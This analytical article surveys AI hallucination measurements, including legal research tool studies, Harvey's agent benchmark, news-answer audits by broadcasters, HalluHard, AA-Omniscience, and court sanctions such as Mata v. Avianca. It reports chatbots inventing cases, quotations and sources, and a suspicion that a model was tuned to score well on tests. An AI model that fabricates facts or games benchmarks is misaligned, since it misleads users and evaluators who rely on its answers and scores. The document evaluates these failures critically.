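Some of these promises depend on a narrow meaning of "hallucination". LexisNexis's promise covers only whether a link leads to a real document. As Magesh and colleagues point out, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would satisfy it. Mike Dahn, who headed Westlaw's product management, told an interviewer that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". The fuller quotation in LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) shows that he was talking mainly about made-up cases and statutes. He may well have been right about those,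 but a lawyer who heard "nearly zero" could easily have concluded that the answers were almost always right.

### The companies' objections and the second version

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, covered Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's main research tool. Thomson Reuters objected that Practical Law was not meant for researching cases and statutes. Practical Law had accepted the false premise that Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*. LawSites reported that when Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker put the same question to Westlaw's tool, it corrected the mistake.

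This was a fair objection to the comparison between companies, but Thomson Reuters was largely responsible for the omission, because it had refused the researchers access to the Westlaw tool three times. It granted access after the first version of the study came out, and the researchers ran all the questions on that tool within days. Westlaw's tool answered far more questions than Practical Law, but its hallucination rate was almost twice as high.

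Dahn replied for Thomson Reuters that the tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests "based on how our customers use it". Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the study included types of questions that customers rarely or never ask.

Some of the gap between 90% and 42% may come from definitions. Magesh and colleagues don't count a refusal or an answer without citations as accurate, so 67% of Westlaw's answers contained no hallucination even though only 42% were accurate. Dahn's post doesn't define accuracy or include the test questions, so the 90% figure can't be checked. Even if it is right, one answer in ten was inaccurate, which falls well short of avoiding hallucinations.

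Magesh and colleagues agree that their questions are not a typical sample of lawyers' work. They deliberately chose difficult ones to test the companies' claim that RAG had solved the problem, not to estimate how often hallucinations occur in practice. Only the companies know what their customers ask. The rare-question argument is also limited, because hallucination rates were only slightly higher for questions about particular places and times than for general research, which includes ordinary points of law and bar exam questions.

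LexisNexis objected on other grounds. It said in a statement published in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) that the researchers had not contacted it, its own analysis suggested a much lower hallucination rate, and a new version released in late April addressed many of the problems. The researchers accept that their results do not apply to the new version. Meanwhile, LexisNexis (2024) used the first version's results in its publicity, contrasting its 65% accuracy with Practical Law's 18%.

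### Legal tools since 2024

The 17% and 33% rates are for products as they were from March to May 2024. The models behind such tools have improved greatly since then, so these rates are poor estimates of how often today's versions hallucinate. The causes of the errors are more likely to have lasted, since courts still overrule cases and a search for similar text still doesn't show which case controls.

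beSpacific's *Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) gives the same warning about the study's age, but also describes a recent failure. In *U.S. v. Farris*, decided on 3 April 2026, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, now a Westlaw product, apparently after August 2025. One brief says nothing about how common such errors are, only that buying a specialist tool did not remove the need to check its work. Courts have also punished lawyers for relying on general chatbots.

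Later tests have mostly covered a wider range of legal work. In 2025 Vals AI, an evaluation company, compared five legal tools with a group of independent lawyers on seven tasks. Harvey, a legal assistant from the company of the same name, performed best overall, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. The comparison with lawyers was useful, but the study did not repeat Magesh and colleagues' test on newer versions of the same products.

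### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

In 2026 Harvey released its own benchmark, in which a model acts as an agent, working through files over many steps to produce a finished document. In one public example, the model gets a set of contracts from a company up for sale. It has to find the clauses that a change of owner would trigger and write a report for the lawyers handling the deal.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its own version with 120 private tasks, five in each of 24 areas of law. Each task has a list of yes-or-no criteria, and the work passes only if it meets all of them. The company's *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports that at the July 2026 launch, the best model, Claude Fable 5, passed 14.2% of the tasks, and 13 of the 28 models passed none. The launch version did not check separately for hallucinations, so a report could pass with a false statement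 in it if no criterion covered that statement.

Version 1.1 closes this gap by checking each piece of work against the files that came with the task. It separates material hallucinations, which would mislead a reader on a point of substance, from minor ones. A single material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero. Harvey and Artificial Analysis added the check after Harvey's studies found that hallucinations strongly affected which work lawyers preferred. Three models now act as judges, and a task's score is the share of them that find every criterion met.

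These are some of the results from Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* as of early December 2026. They cannot be compared with the July scores because the tasks, criteria and judges have changed.

| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (Max) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
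| Muse Wonder Full (Max) | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | 90.6% | 0.03 | 8.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Artificial Analysis doesn't list how many pieces of work met every criterion and then lost their credit because of a hallucination, but the averages limit how many there could be. Astra for Law averaged 0.03 material hallucinations per task, or about four in 120 tasks, so they can have spoiled at most four tasks, or about three percentage points of its score. Even without the new check, it would have failed about three quarters of the tasks because it missed at least one criterion in each. Missing one is easy when a task has many criteria. For example, a model that met each of 27 independent criteria 94.4% of the time would meet them all in only 21% of tasks.

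For Muse Spark, the check probably mattered much more. It met the largest share of criteria in the table, so a buyer who looked only at the criteria would have ranked it first, but it averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task. If these fell at random, only about 19% of its tasks would be free of them, and its score could not be higher than that. In practice they probably cluster in the harder tasks, so more than 19% would be free of them.

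These rates can't be compared with the 17% for Lexis+ AI to measure progress. Harvey's tasks come with the relevant files, so the model does not have to find the governing case among millions of documents, and the hallucination check tests whether answers are faithful to those files. A low rate suggests that the best models now rarely misstate a contract they have been given, but it doesn't show how often they would rely on an overruled case from a database.

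The test also depends on three automatic judges, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5, whose developers all have models on the leaderboard. Artificial Analysis found little sign that the judges favoured their own developers' models, and it averages the three verdicts to limit any bias. Harvey, which sells legal AI, wrote the tasks and helped to design the hallucination check. Vals AI runs the benchmark separately, using Harvey's software and grading rules with some changes, and warns that its results are not comparable with Artificial Analysis's.

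## Chatbots that answer questions about the news

Chatbots that answer questions about the news usually search the open web, where anyone can publish and many pages are out of date, rather than a database that a publisher maintains, as legal research tools do. In a large 2025 test organised by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public service broadcasters, 45% of the chatbots' answers had at least one significant problem (*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). These problems include missing links and missing background as well as hallucinations, so the 45% figure isn't a hallucination rate.

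### How journalists scored the answers

Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries took part, including NPR in the United States, ZDF in Germany and Suspilne in Ukraine. In late May and early June 2025, they put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages altogether. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and the organisers did not pick them for difficulty. In each prompt, the broadcasters also asked the assistant to use their own sources where possible.

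The Finnish broadcaster Yle ran the questions in Finnish and Swedish, bringing the total to 23 sets and 2,760 possible answers. Journalists rated 2,709 of them. They judged whether each answer was accurate, whether its sources supported it, whether it separated opinion from fact, whether it added opinions to the broadcaster's reporting, and whether it gave a non-expert enough context. For each point, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. Counting minor issues, 81% of the answers had a problem.

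The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. This variation may partly reflect how well the assistants handle each language and how strict the journalists were. The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, since they want regulators to step in and AI companies to link prominently to their work. A few verdicts look harsh. For example, the Dutch broadcaster NOS objected when ChatGPT described "positive steps" against climate change, because "positive" expresses a value. But many of the published errors concern a date, a name or a quotation, which readers can check.

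### Which problems are hallucinations

| Significant problem | Share | Out of | Is it a hallucination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% | All answers | If the answer invents a source or credits one with something it doesn't contain, but not if a link is merely missing |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% | All answers | Yes |
| Altered, invented or misattributed quotations | 12% | The 1,053 answers with a direct quotation | Yes |
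| Missing context | 14% | All answers | Usually not |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | All answers | Often, because the source gave it only as someone's view |
| Opinion added to a broadcaster's reporting | 6% | The 2,221 answers that referred to the broadcaster's content | Yes, if the source doesn't contain it |

An answer can appear in several rows, so the shares can't be added up. The hallucination rate is about 20% of answers if we count only false statements, and between 20% and 45% if we also count true statements with a source that doesn't support them.

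When the BBC asked Perplexity why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, the answer included a list of "key quotes". Sharon Graham, the head of the Unite union, had said that her members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts" of up to £8,000, but Perplexity quoted her as saying that they "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". This would have been acceptable as a paraphrase, but the answer contradicts its source because it presents the words as a direct quotation. Two other quotations, credited to the union and the city council, appear to be made up.

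Missing context can also produce a false statement. When the Flemish broadcaster VRT asked whether climate change was getting better, ChatGPT answered that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or 11%. According to its source, researchers had recorded 219 disasters but had enough information to investigate only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%. The EBU and BBC list this as a problem of context, but it is also a factual error, because the researchers had not analysed all 219 events.

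### Results by assistant

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Missing context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | about 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | about 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | about 10% |

The four assistants hardly differed in accuracy, with significant errors in 18% to 22% of their answers. Gemini came last mainly because of its sourcing. It gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and 54% contained a phrase such as "according to RTVE" with no link or with a link to another publisher. Without Gemini, the overall share of answers with a significant problem would have been about 34%.

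The prompt may have caused some of Gemini's problems. The EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini responded to the request for a broadcaster's sources by mentioning the broadcaster without using its articles. People who don't name a source in their question might see this less often.

The BBC had tested the same four assistants in December 2024. In the BBC's own sets of answers, 362 in 2024 and 237 in 2025, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. If we treat the answers as random samples, that drop is too large to put down to chance, but the fall in accuracy problems from 31% to 25% could be chance. Two changes in method also make the rounds harder to compare. The BBC used paid versions of some assistants in 2024 and free ones in 2025, which probably made the later results worse. The organisers of the 2025 test also had to set the questions further in advance, so fewer of them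 concerned stories that were still changing, which probably made the results better.

Of 3,113 questions, including extra ones that some broadcasters added, the assistants refused to answer only 17 (0.5%), compared with 3% in the first BBC round. A BBC journalist complained that Gemini filled gaps with explanation where a good reporter would have said that nobody knew yet.

### What makes the open web difficult

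Search engines return old pages along with new ones. When the BBC asked about bird flu, Copilot answered that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. The answer may have been faithful to the article, but it was almost twenty years out of date. An answer can also be out of date when the page it cites is current. Copilot told NOS that Francis was the current pope and then gave the date of his death, 21 April 2025, citing the same Wikipedia page for both. It had presumably combined the page with what the model learned in training, when Francis was still alive.

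Assistants can also mistake satire for news. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical radio segment as if it were a news report, and altered the quotation. Perplexity based part of an answer about Tesla's unpopularity on a satirical column without mentioning that it was satire.

The sources chatbots use are often several steps removed from the original report. Gemini's answer about Musk also relied on a Wikipedia page, which credited a claim to "some media outlets" and referred to a *Le Monde* article behind a paywall. Radio-Canada counted 108 sources in ChatGPT's answers and found that 58% were Wikipedia pages. Copies and summaries can repeat a mistake from the original, and several that depend on the same report can look like independent confirmation.

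Many publishers block AI companies from their sites. The broadcasters that did so lifted their blocks for the test, so the assistants had better material than usual. When assistants can't reach good sources, their searches may find worse ones. In answers to Czech Radio, both ChatGPT and Copilot cited a site that Czech military intelligence had linked to Russian disinformation. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported a similar problem in July 2026.

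News reports may disagree simply because they come from different days. The question "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" was among those that caused the most trouble, and 47% of answers to it had significant problems other than sourcing. Shortly after the earthquake, the US Geological Survey published a forecast that gave a 35% probability of between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths. Gemini's answer to the Spanish broadcaster RTVE said only that the agency had estimated the toll could exceed 10,000. A forecast reported this way looks like evidence about the actual toll to someone reading it months later.

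A chatbot can also make an error when its search finds nothing. Perplexity found no mention of Musk's gesture on the website of the Georgian broadcaster GPB, and answered that, according to the site, Musk had not made a Nazi salute.

### News tests in 2026

The EBU does not seem to have repeated the full study yet. The figures from October 2025 were still in use at an event in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). A Polish research organisation has replicated the study, and Markowska (2026) reports similar results in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*.

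Chatbots did better in a different kind of test. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models for 14 days on 150 new questions a day about emerging news, for a total of 12,600 answers. On average, 88.1% were correct, or 91.9% without GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model included for reference. Gemini 3 Flash made about one error in 22 questions and GPT-5 about one in seven.

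These results are compatible with the broadcasters' 45%, because a model can answer a short factual question correctly without giving a suitable source or enough background. The 12% of wrong answers here is more comparable to the 20% of answers with significant accuracy problems in the broadcasters' test. The newer models and shorter answers may each explain part of that gap.

The newsletter article *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes what appears to be the same experiment, by Mirac Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford University and the company Together AI. The models were weakest at finding the relevant reports.

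### HalluHard and the sources behind the claims

Journalists take a long time to check news answers, and some spent hours on a single one. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of check for questions that remain difficult even when a model can search. The benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Many of the legal questions come from Magesh and colleagues' test of legal research tools. After each of the first two answers, another language model writes a natural follow-up question, so every conversation has three turns. The prompts require a citation for every factual claim.

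For the three subjects other than programming, the checking works as follows:

1. A model extracts individual claims from an answer, each with the source cited for it. The researchers sample five claims per answer.
2. Another model searches for the source and can refine its search up to five times. In each round, the software typically opens up to two web pages and one PDF file.
3. The software selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
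4. A judge model decides whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as hallucinated.

Many earlier checkers read only the short extracts in search results. Opening the full text matters because a model can cite a suitable paper and still invent a detail about it. Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim that SimpleQA, a set of questions, includes time-sensitive knowledge. SimpleQA exists, but the SimpleQA paper says its answers should not change over time.

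The judge is reasonably reliable. Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims by hand, and the judge agreed with their joint verdicts on 97.0% of sources and 87.9% of content. It is also strict. In the legal questions, a claim fails if it is only partially supported or if one detail in a citation, such as the year, is wrong.

For programming, the judge counts the whole answer as hallucinated if it includes a package, import or function call that does not exist. The averages in the last row below therefore mix rates per claim with rates per answer.

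| Subject | GPT-5.2 thinking | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search helped both models a great deal on research and medicine. It made no clear difference to GPT-5.2 on law or to Claude on programming, where the small increases could be due to chance. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The rates without search are higher than most users would see, because the prompt made the models cite sources from memory.

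### Fewer invented sources, but many unsupported claims

Search could remove errors, or it could replace invented sources with real ones that don't support the claim. Fan and colleagues reported separate failure rates for sources and content on the research questions. Subtracting source failures from total failures leaves the claims that cite a real, correctly identified source that doesn't support them.

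| Model | Search | Invented or wrongly identified source | Real source, unsupported claim | Total hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | Off | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | On | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search improved GPT-5.2's results almost entirely by reducing the number of claims with bad sources. The share of claims with a real source that didn't support them stayed at about 46%. For Claude, search halved that share and also reduced the number of claims with bad sources. The errors that remain are mostly harder to notice, like the real but misdescribed cases in legal research. About seven in eight of GPT-5.2's hallucinated claims had a real source when it used search, up from less than two-thirds without it.

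Fan and colleagues suggest that the models may differ because GPT-5.2 retrieved research papers more often, while Claude cited more encyclopaedic pages. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from their search results. A model that has seen only a paper's title and summary may fill in the details itself. If this is the main cause, better tools for reading files should help more than better search.

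### Errors in later turns

In the legal, research and medical conversations, hallucination rates generally rose with each turn. Fan and colleagues think models build on their own earlier mistakes, because each new answer depends on the whole conversation. For example, when GPT-5.2 answered research questions without reasoning, about 20% of the incorrect sources in its first answers (34 of 166) came up again later. The share was 4% for Claude Opus 4.5.

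Repeated sources are therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase. Users often ask for more detail in a follow-up question than in the first one, and details are harder to get right. Programming conversations showed the opposite trend. Users tended to start with a broad request to build something and then narrow it to one function or fault, which gave the model fewer chances to invent code.

### Google's AI Overviews

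Google shows AI Overviews, short answers written by a model, above its ordinary search results. At the request of the *New York Times*, the start-up Oumi tested them with questions from SimpleQA. The questions aren't about the news, but the test covers a product that people see without choosing to use a chatbot. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Oumi analysed 4,326 searches and found that 85% of the answers were correct in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, when it used Gemini 3.

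Over the same period, the answers became more accurate, but the links became less useful for checking them. The share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% in October to 56% in February. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the newspaper's article, calls such answers "ungrounded". Combined with the accuracy rates, these shares imply that about 54% of all answers were both correct and fully supported in October, and about 40% in February.

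Google replied that the study had "serious holes". SimpleQA contains mistakes in about 3% of its questions, according to an estimate cited by Fan and colleagues, so Oumi may have marked a few correct answers wrong. The Decoder points out that the study doesn't show whether people would have found better answers in ordinary search results.

Few people would notice an unsupported link in a chatbot's answer. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports survey results from the Reuters Institute, which studies journalism. In 2026, 10% of respondents used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 4% said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines.

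## Factual questions answered from memory

When a chatbot doesn't search and the user supplies no document, the model answers from what it retained in training. The answer has no source text to match, so a tester can check only whether it is true. AA-Omniscience is a large test of this kind. Artificial Analysis launched it in November 2025 with 6,000 questions and cut it to a revised set of 3,000 in October 2026.

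### The questions and the four grades

The questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose fields where people already use language models and where details matter. Together these fields account for 44% of US wages.

A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources, then revised or dropped the unclear ones. For example, courts have addressed remoteness of damage in contract law in many cases, so the program narrowed a question on it to a Privy Council case from 2020. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, which tested knowledge of a web page more than of Python. It also tried the questions on models from several developers to make sure the final set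 was hard. The error rates therefore partly reflect this selection, and people who ask easier questions should see fewer errors.

The model receives the topic and the question, with instructions to give only the answer and to admit ignorance rather than answer wrongly. Another model compares the answer with a reference answer and gives it one of four grades. One question requires the heating value of coke made from coal, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

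| Answer | Grade |
|---|---|
| 24.8 | Correct |
| 25 | Partly correct |
| 28.0 | Incorrect |
| Not certain without checking a reliable source | Not attempted |

Artificial Analysis publishes accuracy (the share of all questions answered correctly), a net score, and a hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of all those not fully correct). Any two of these can be used to calculate the percentage of wrong answers. If accuracy *A* and net score *N* are both out of 100, that percentage is *A* − *N*. If accuracy isn't given, it can be calculated from the net score and the hallucination rate *H*, written as a fraction, as (*N* + 100*H*) / (1 + *H*).

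### Knowing the answer and knowing when to decline

Accuracy mainly reflects what a model retained from training, while the hallucination rate reflects how often it answers wrongly when it can't produce the right answer. At the launch, Grok 4 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, were both 39% accurate. But Grok 4 had a hallucination rate of 64% and GPT-5 had one of 81%, so Grok 4 gave about 39 wrong answers per 100 questions and GPT-5 gave about 49.

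GPT-5.5 is a more extreme case. In April 2026 it had the highest accuracy on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard, 57%, but a net score of only 20. It therefore gave about 37 wrong answers per 100 questions, and it declined or gave a partly correct answer on only about 6. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, was 37 out of 43, or 86%. Across all questions, it was right more often than wrong. But it guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer, even though the prompt had invited it to decline.

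Larger models tend to answer more questions correctly, but they are not consistently better at declining to answer when they would be wrong. Jackson and colleagues found that among models whose size is public, accuracy rose with size but hallucination rates did not reliably fall. In September 2026, the lowest hallucination rate on their leaderboard was 1%, achieved by MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined to answer almost every question.

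Developers can also reduce a model's wrong answers without much changing how many it gets right. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a net score of 13 in November 2025 and was 14 points more accurate than Grok 4. That works out at about 53 right answers and 40 wrong ones per 100 questions. According to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, the next version's hallucination rate was 38 points lower. Its net score in April was 33, so it gave roughly 54 right answers and 21 wrong ones. These are estimates from rounded figures, but they suggest that wrong answers fell by almost half while right ones hardly changed.

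### Why versions 1 and 1.1 can't be compared

According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis made version 1.1 by removing questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had published with version 1. It also added new questions and revised old ones that were ambiguous or contained errors.

Removing easy questions lowers a score even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. If the tester removes 20 questions that the model got right, its accuracy drops from 60% to 50% and its net score from 40 to 25. Its hallucination rate stays at 50%, because that rate includes only the questions it got wrong or declined.

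That effect can't explain the drop in Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate from 15% on version 1 to 4% on version 1.1. The new and corrected questions are a more likely cause. When a reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked as hallucinating, so correcting the reference lowers its measured rate. Artificial Analysis doesn't say how many questions it corrected, so it isn't clear how much of the drop this explains.

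Even scores on version 1 are not all strictly comparable, because the company changed the grader. It first used Gemini 2.5 Flash and was using Gemini 3 Flash by the summer of 2026. On 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Luna would replace it. The company reported that the update, which also affected other tests, moved most models by less than a point on its overall Intelligence Index. But AA-Omniscience was only one of about ten tests in that index, so the hallucination results could have changed by more than the index did.

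### Right, wrong and declined answers per 100 questions

At the start of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate and Gemini 4 Carbon the highest net score. The table converts their results into answers per 100 questions and adds three results from version 1. Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon* gives the version 1 figures for Argon and GPT-6 Astra. The leaderboard's headline figures don't separate partly correct answers from abstentions, so the table puts both in one column. Some rows don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

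| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 63 | 19 | 18 | 51% | 44 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 | 51 | 7 | 42 | 15% | 44 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.1 | at most 49 | about 2 | at least 49 | 4% | at most 46 |

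The last row gives limits because Argon's accuracy on version 1.1 is not among the top results that Artificial Analysis lists. Its net score is also outside the top three, so it is at most 46, the score of third-placed Fable. With a hallucination rate of 4%, Argon's accuracy is therefore at most 49%.

Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* gives Astra's rate as 54% instead of 51%, which may be a slip, since it gives the same figure for GPT-6.1 Sol. The difference amounts to about one wrong answer per 100 questions.

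Argon and Astra have the same net score on version 1, but they would be very different to use. Argon gave about 12 fewer right answers than Astra and 12 fewer wrong ones, which cancel out in the net score. On version 1.1, Fable gave about 9 more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones, so someone who can easily spot and discard a wrong answer might still prefer Fable.

Carbon has the highest net score, but Argon has a lower hallucination rate, although the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) describes Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate. Carbon's score of 54 was held down mostly by the questions it declined, though the article treats it as a sign that even leading models are far from reliable. Among answers that were clearly right or wrong, about 93% of Carbon's were right, compared with 76% of Fable's.

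If we treat the 3,000 questions as a random sample, the net score has a margin of error of about 2 points either way for Carbon and 3 for Fable. Carbon's 6-point lead over second-placed Claude Opus 5.5 is probably too large to be due to chance, but the 2-point gap between Opus and Fable could be due to chance. The order may also have changed since then, because Artificial Analysis (2026) lists later releases from both Google and OpenAI, including Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November.

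### What produced Gemini's low rate

Google has said little publicly about why Argon hallucinates less. According to thezvi's blog post *Gemini 4 Argon*, the model card describes the usual kinds of training data and methods, and lists hallucinations only as a general limitation of frontier models. Engadget's report on the launch gives the 15% rate but no cause. The pattern of answers suggests that Google trained the model to decline more often, but this is an inference from the scores.

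The news reports all repeat Artificial Analysis's measurement, so they don't independently confirm the low rate. Artificial Analysis is, however, separate from Google, and it found low rates for Argon on two versions of the test and for Carbon on one. Google at first limited both models to its Fairwind programme for governments and other trusted partners, so few outsiders could check these results.

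Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report in which two people raised the possibility that Google tuned Argon to do well on tests, though they don't seem to have meant AA-Omniscience in particular. Memorised questions are unlikely to explain Argon's low rate, because it was even lower after Artificial Analysis removed the questions it had published. But the prompt that invites models to decline is also public, and a developer could train a model to respond to that kind of wording. Running the questions again without the invitation would show how much Argon's tendency to decline depends on it.

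A low rate also has a drawback if the model declines questions it could have answered correctly. The published scores can't measure how often that happens, because nobody sees the answer the model would have given. On version 1, Astra answered about 12 more questions per 100 correctly than Argon, but Argon presumably couldn't have answered some of those correctly.

Carbon may be a closer comparison, as it comes from the same family. On version 1.1, it gave at least 10 more right answers per 100 than Argon and only 2 or 3 more wrong ones. If the two models have similar factual knowledge, Argon lost about four right answers for each wrong one it avoided by declining to answer more often. If Carbon has more knowledge, Argon lost fewer right answers this way.

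A better test would make Argon answer the questions it had declined and count how many it got right. If it guessed on all 42 declined questions in its version 1 row and got 12 right, its accuracy would rise to 63%, the same as Astra's, but its net score would drop from 44 to 26. Guessing on these questions would raise its net score only if Argon got more than half of them right.

### The developers' own tests

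Part of Google's factual accuracy benchmark, FACTS, also asks models to answer from memory. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that GPT-5 declined about 13% of these questions and answered 55.7% correctly, or 64.3% of those it attempted. That leaves about 31 wrong answers per 100 questions, which would be a hallucination rate of about 70% under Artificial Analysis's definition. Claude 4 Sonnet declined 45% of the questions. These are 2025 models, but the results support AA-Omniscience's main finding, on a different set of questions, that models differ widely in how readily they decline.

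OpenAI's error rates for ChatGPT traffic reflect everyday use more closely, but they can't be compared with results from a test of memory because the models could browse the web.

Developers also differ in how much they disclose. Werth's *Google refuses to disclose Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucination rates, raising transparency concerns* criticises Google for withholding the kind of figures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish. Google's later safety report on Argon runs to 217 pages, and thezvi's overall reading is that hallucinations are down. But thezvi also complains that many of the scores were hard to interpret, and that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. Improvements over baselines chosen that way may be real, but they are of little use for comparing Argon with other companies' models.

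### Short answers, one grader and no search

Every question asks for a short, exact answer, such as a name, a date or a number. This makes grading easier, but it also gives the model an obvious place to decline. In a long answer, a model can add a date or a name that nobody requested, and a model that holds back on short questions may not do so there. The paper also acknowledges that the questions are all in English and rely heavily on sources from English-speaking countries.

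Using a single grader is less of a problem here than in a test of summaries, because the grader only has to compare two short answers. Artificial Analysis says it chose GPT-5.6 Luna for its strong agreement with human judgement. Some cases are still awkward under the grading instructions published with version 1. An answer of "100.2 million" is correct when the reference is "100 million", but "28.1 million" is only partly correct when the reference is 28. An answer of "1.5" is incorrect for a software version numbered 1.5.0, although the instructions describe it as correct but incomplete, which seems to fit the partly correct grade. That grade carries no penalty.

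Small inconsistencies like these matter more as models improve. If 1% of the reference answers are wrong, they could account for about half of Argon's wrong answers on version 1.1 but only a twentieth of Fable's. A model that knew everything would be marked right on 99 of every 100 questions and wrong on the other, so its hallucination rate would be 100%.

The models also had no tools, whereas many chatbots can search the web. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model with limited knowledge but good restraint may suit chatbots that can search, because it can look up what it doesn't know. If the models searched whenever they would otherwise have declined to answer, Argon would look up as many as 42 of every 100 questions on version 1. GPT-5.5 would look up at most 6 and would still answer 37 incorrectly without searching.

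## Court briefs that cite invented cases

A chatbot that answers from memory can make up a court decision, including its judges, year and page number. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database of rulings on such errors, describes the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research an injury claim against an airline, and at least six of the decisions they cited did not exist. When the court questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and filed supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name was on a false opinion.

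Castel attached one of the invented opinions to his ruling as an example. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis both copied the opinion's text at first, with links to the other fake cases it cited. They removed the text within a few days.

### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

The penalty was much heavier in a trademark case before the same New York court. Flycatcher, a toy company, had sued Affable Avenue and several other businesses. On 20 June 2025, Affable's lawyer, Steven Feldman, filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims. Judge Failla describes what followed in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*.

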